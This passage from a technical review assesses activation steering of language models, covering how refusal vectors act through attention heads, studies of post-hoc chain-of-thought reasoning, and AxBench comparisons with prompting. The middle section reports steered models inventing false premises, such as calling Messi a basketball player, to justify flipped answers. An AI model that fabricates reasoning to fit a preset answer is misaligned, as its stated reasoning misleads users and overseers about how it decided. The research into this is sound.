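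An attention head's pattern determines which earlier positions it reads, and its value vectors determine what it copies from them. Cheng and colleagues froze the patterns and the values separately at their unsteered state and measured how much the steering effect fell. Freezing the patterns removed 8.8 percentage points on average and 15 in the worst case, while freezing the values removed 64. The vector therefore worked mostly by changing what heads copied, and it hardly changed which positions they copied from.

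The steering vector's direct contribution to an attention head's output is the same for every prompt, apart from its size. This is enough for refusal, because the same push towards words such as "forbidden" suits any harmful request, but arithmetic needs different content at every step. If reasoning vectors act the same way, they could encourage a habit such as writing out the steps, but the model's ordinary computation would still have to get each step right. This is an inference from refusal, which Cheng and colleagues studied at only one layer per model. The inference applies less to integrated policy gradient, which multiplies coordinates by a factor, so the change depends on each coordinate's value at that token.

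Three steering vectors trained in different ways pointed in fairly different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), yet their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and each vector worked through the others' circuits. Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect if they chose the entries by attribution.

Their path would also suit reasoning, because it covers the range that steering uses, from no vector to full strength. Integrated policy gradient's path stops where steering starts. A researcher could instead increase the factor on the selected coordinates from 1 to 1.1, sample new rollouts at each step and average the policy gradients. The resulting scores would add up to the change in accuracy that steering produces.

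### Whether steering changes the reasoning or only the answer

A steered model can give a different answer without reasoning differently. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied cases where a model settles on its answer before writing any reasoning. They asked five Gemma and Qwen models yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, social norms and sport, and told them to reason step by step before answering.

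One study computed the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" responses at the last token before the reasoning began. The projection of a new activation onto this direction predicted the final answer very well on three of the tasks. On most of them, it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time. On logic problems, where written reasoning helped the most, it did so only 69% to 88% of the time. For most combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers.

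Cox and colleagues then added or subtracted the direction at every token of the response on questions the model had answered correctly. This often flipped the answer, more often than random directions of the same length did. The random directions also had a noticeable effect, and their flip rate levelled off at about 50%, as it would if the model were guessing.

Another language model checked whether the steered reasoning contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from what came before it. In some responses, the steered model invented facts to fit the new answer. For example, when asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw, the model answered correctly without steering, but when steered towards "yes" it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other responses, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. As the steering strength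 increased, more responses had both faults.

Accuracy can't distinguish these flips from better reasoning. If steering can attach a bad argument to a wrong answer, it might also attach one to a right answer, and a benchmark would count that as an improvement. This is less likely on hard maths problems, where a model rarely knows the answer before it works through the steps. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, steering did change a step. The unsteered model solved for when a lemon tree's profit reaches zero and answered 12 years, while the steered model solved for when it becomes positive and gave the correct answer, 13. A few chosen examples can't show how often steering changes the reasoning in this way, but grading the steps of every response that steering corrected would.

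Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, so the vector may have influenced the answer directly. They suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins, a control that would suit any method that steers every token.

### The case for optimism

The best steering methods have improved quickly. On AxBench, which scores concept, relevance and fluency together out of 2, difference of means scored 0.18 on Gemma-2-2B and prompting scored 0.73. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, May 2026) introduced FLAS, which scored 1.02 on concepts it had not seen in training, compared with 0.76 for prompting. On Gemma-2-9B its lead was small, at 1.11 to 1.09. Poor results for simple vectors may therefore be due more to how researchers find the vectors than to any limit on steering.

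Most attribution-guided methods apply the same steering strength everywhere, which could also be improved. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats a successful prompt as a kind of steering and trains a vector to copy its effect, with a different strength at each token. The resulting PSR methods, which include A-PSR, beat existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench.

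Steering has also beaten a chain-of-thought prompt on a reasoning task. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to judge whether an argument is valid even when its conclusion is unbelievable. In English, steering scored 95.0 with Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 81.7 for the chain-of-thought prompt and 98.6 for fine-tuning. With Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 98.3, 69.9 and 98.8, respectively.

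Steering may be especially good at removing unwanted behaviors. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found that three steering methods each removed toxic language better than prompting or fine-tuning did. If this holds for reasoning, attribution-guided steering could help suppress behaviors such as endless rechecking, even if it can't add skills.

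### The case against

The gains on AxBench shrink in broader tests. Yang and colleagues report that FLAS kept only 43% of its improvement when the prompts changed language, while prompting kept all of its own. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting remained stronger on IFEval, a test of detailed instructions, because one vector can't represent complicated requirements. Multi-step reasoning is at least as complicated, so steering it with one vector may run into the same limit.

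The result on valid arguments also has weaknesses. Scores on tests of factual knowledge fell sharply as steering suppressed the meaning of the text, so the method improved one ability by damaging another. Fluency appeared to hold up at moderate steering strength, but the researchers measured it by perplexity, which is low when another model can easily predict the text. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and a language model's ratings of fluency, because a steered model that repeats itself is very predictable. One of their steered models, given the concept "carrot", wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. A simple measure of word variety had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

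Macocco and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Steering brought new concepts into the base models' text but made it much less fluent. It barely worked on the instruction-trained versions, and most of their responses looked the same as unsteered ones. Cox and colleagues tried their method on one model trained to reason and had little success changing its answers, although they could still predict some of them. People mostly use models with one or both kinds of training.

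Steering may also become less effective as models grow, as Macocco and colleagues found when they tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The experiments on attribution-guided reasoning mostly use models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, which are at or below the small end of what people now use for hard problems. Nobody has shown that steering a component selected by attribution improves reasoning in a model that already reasons well.
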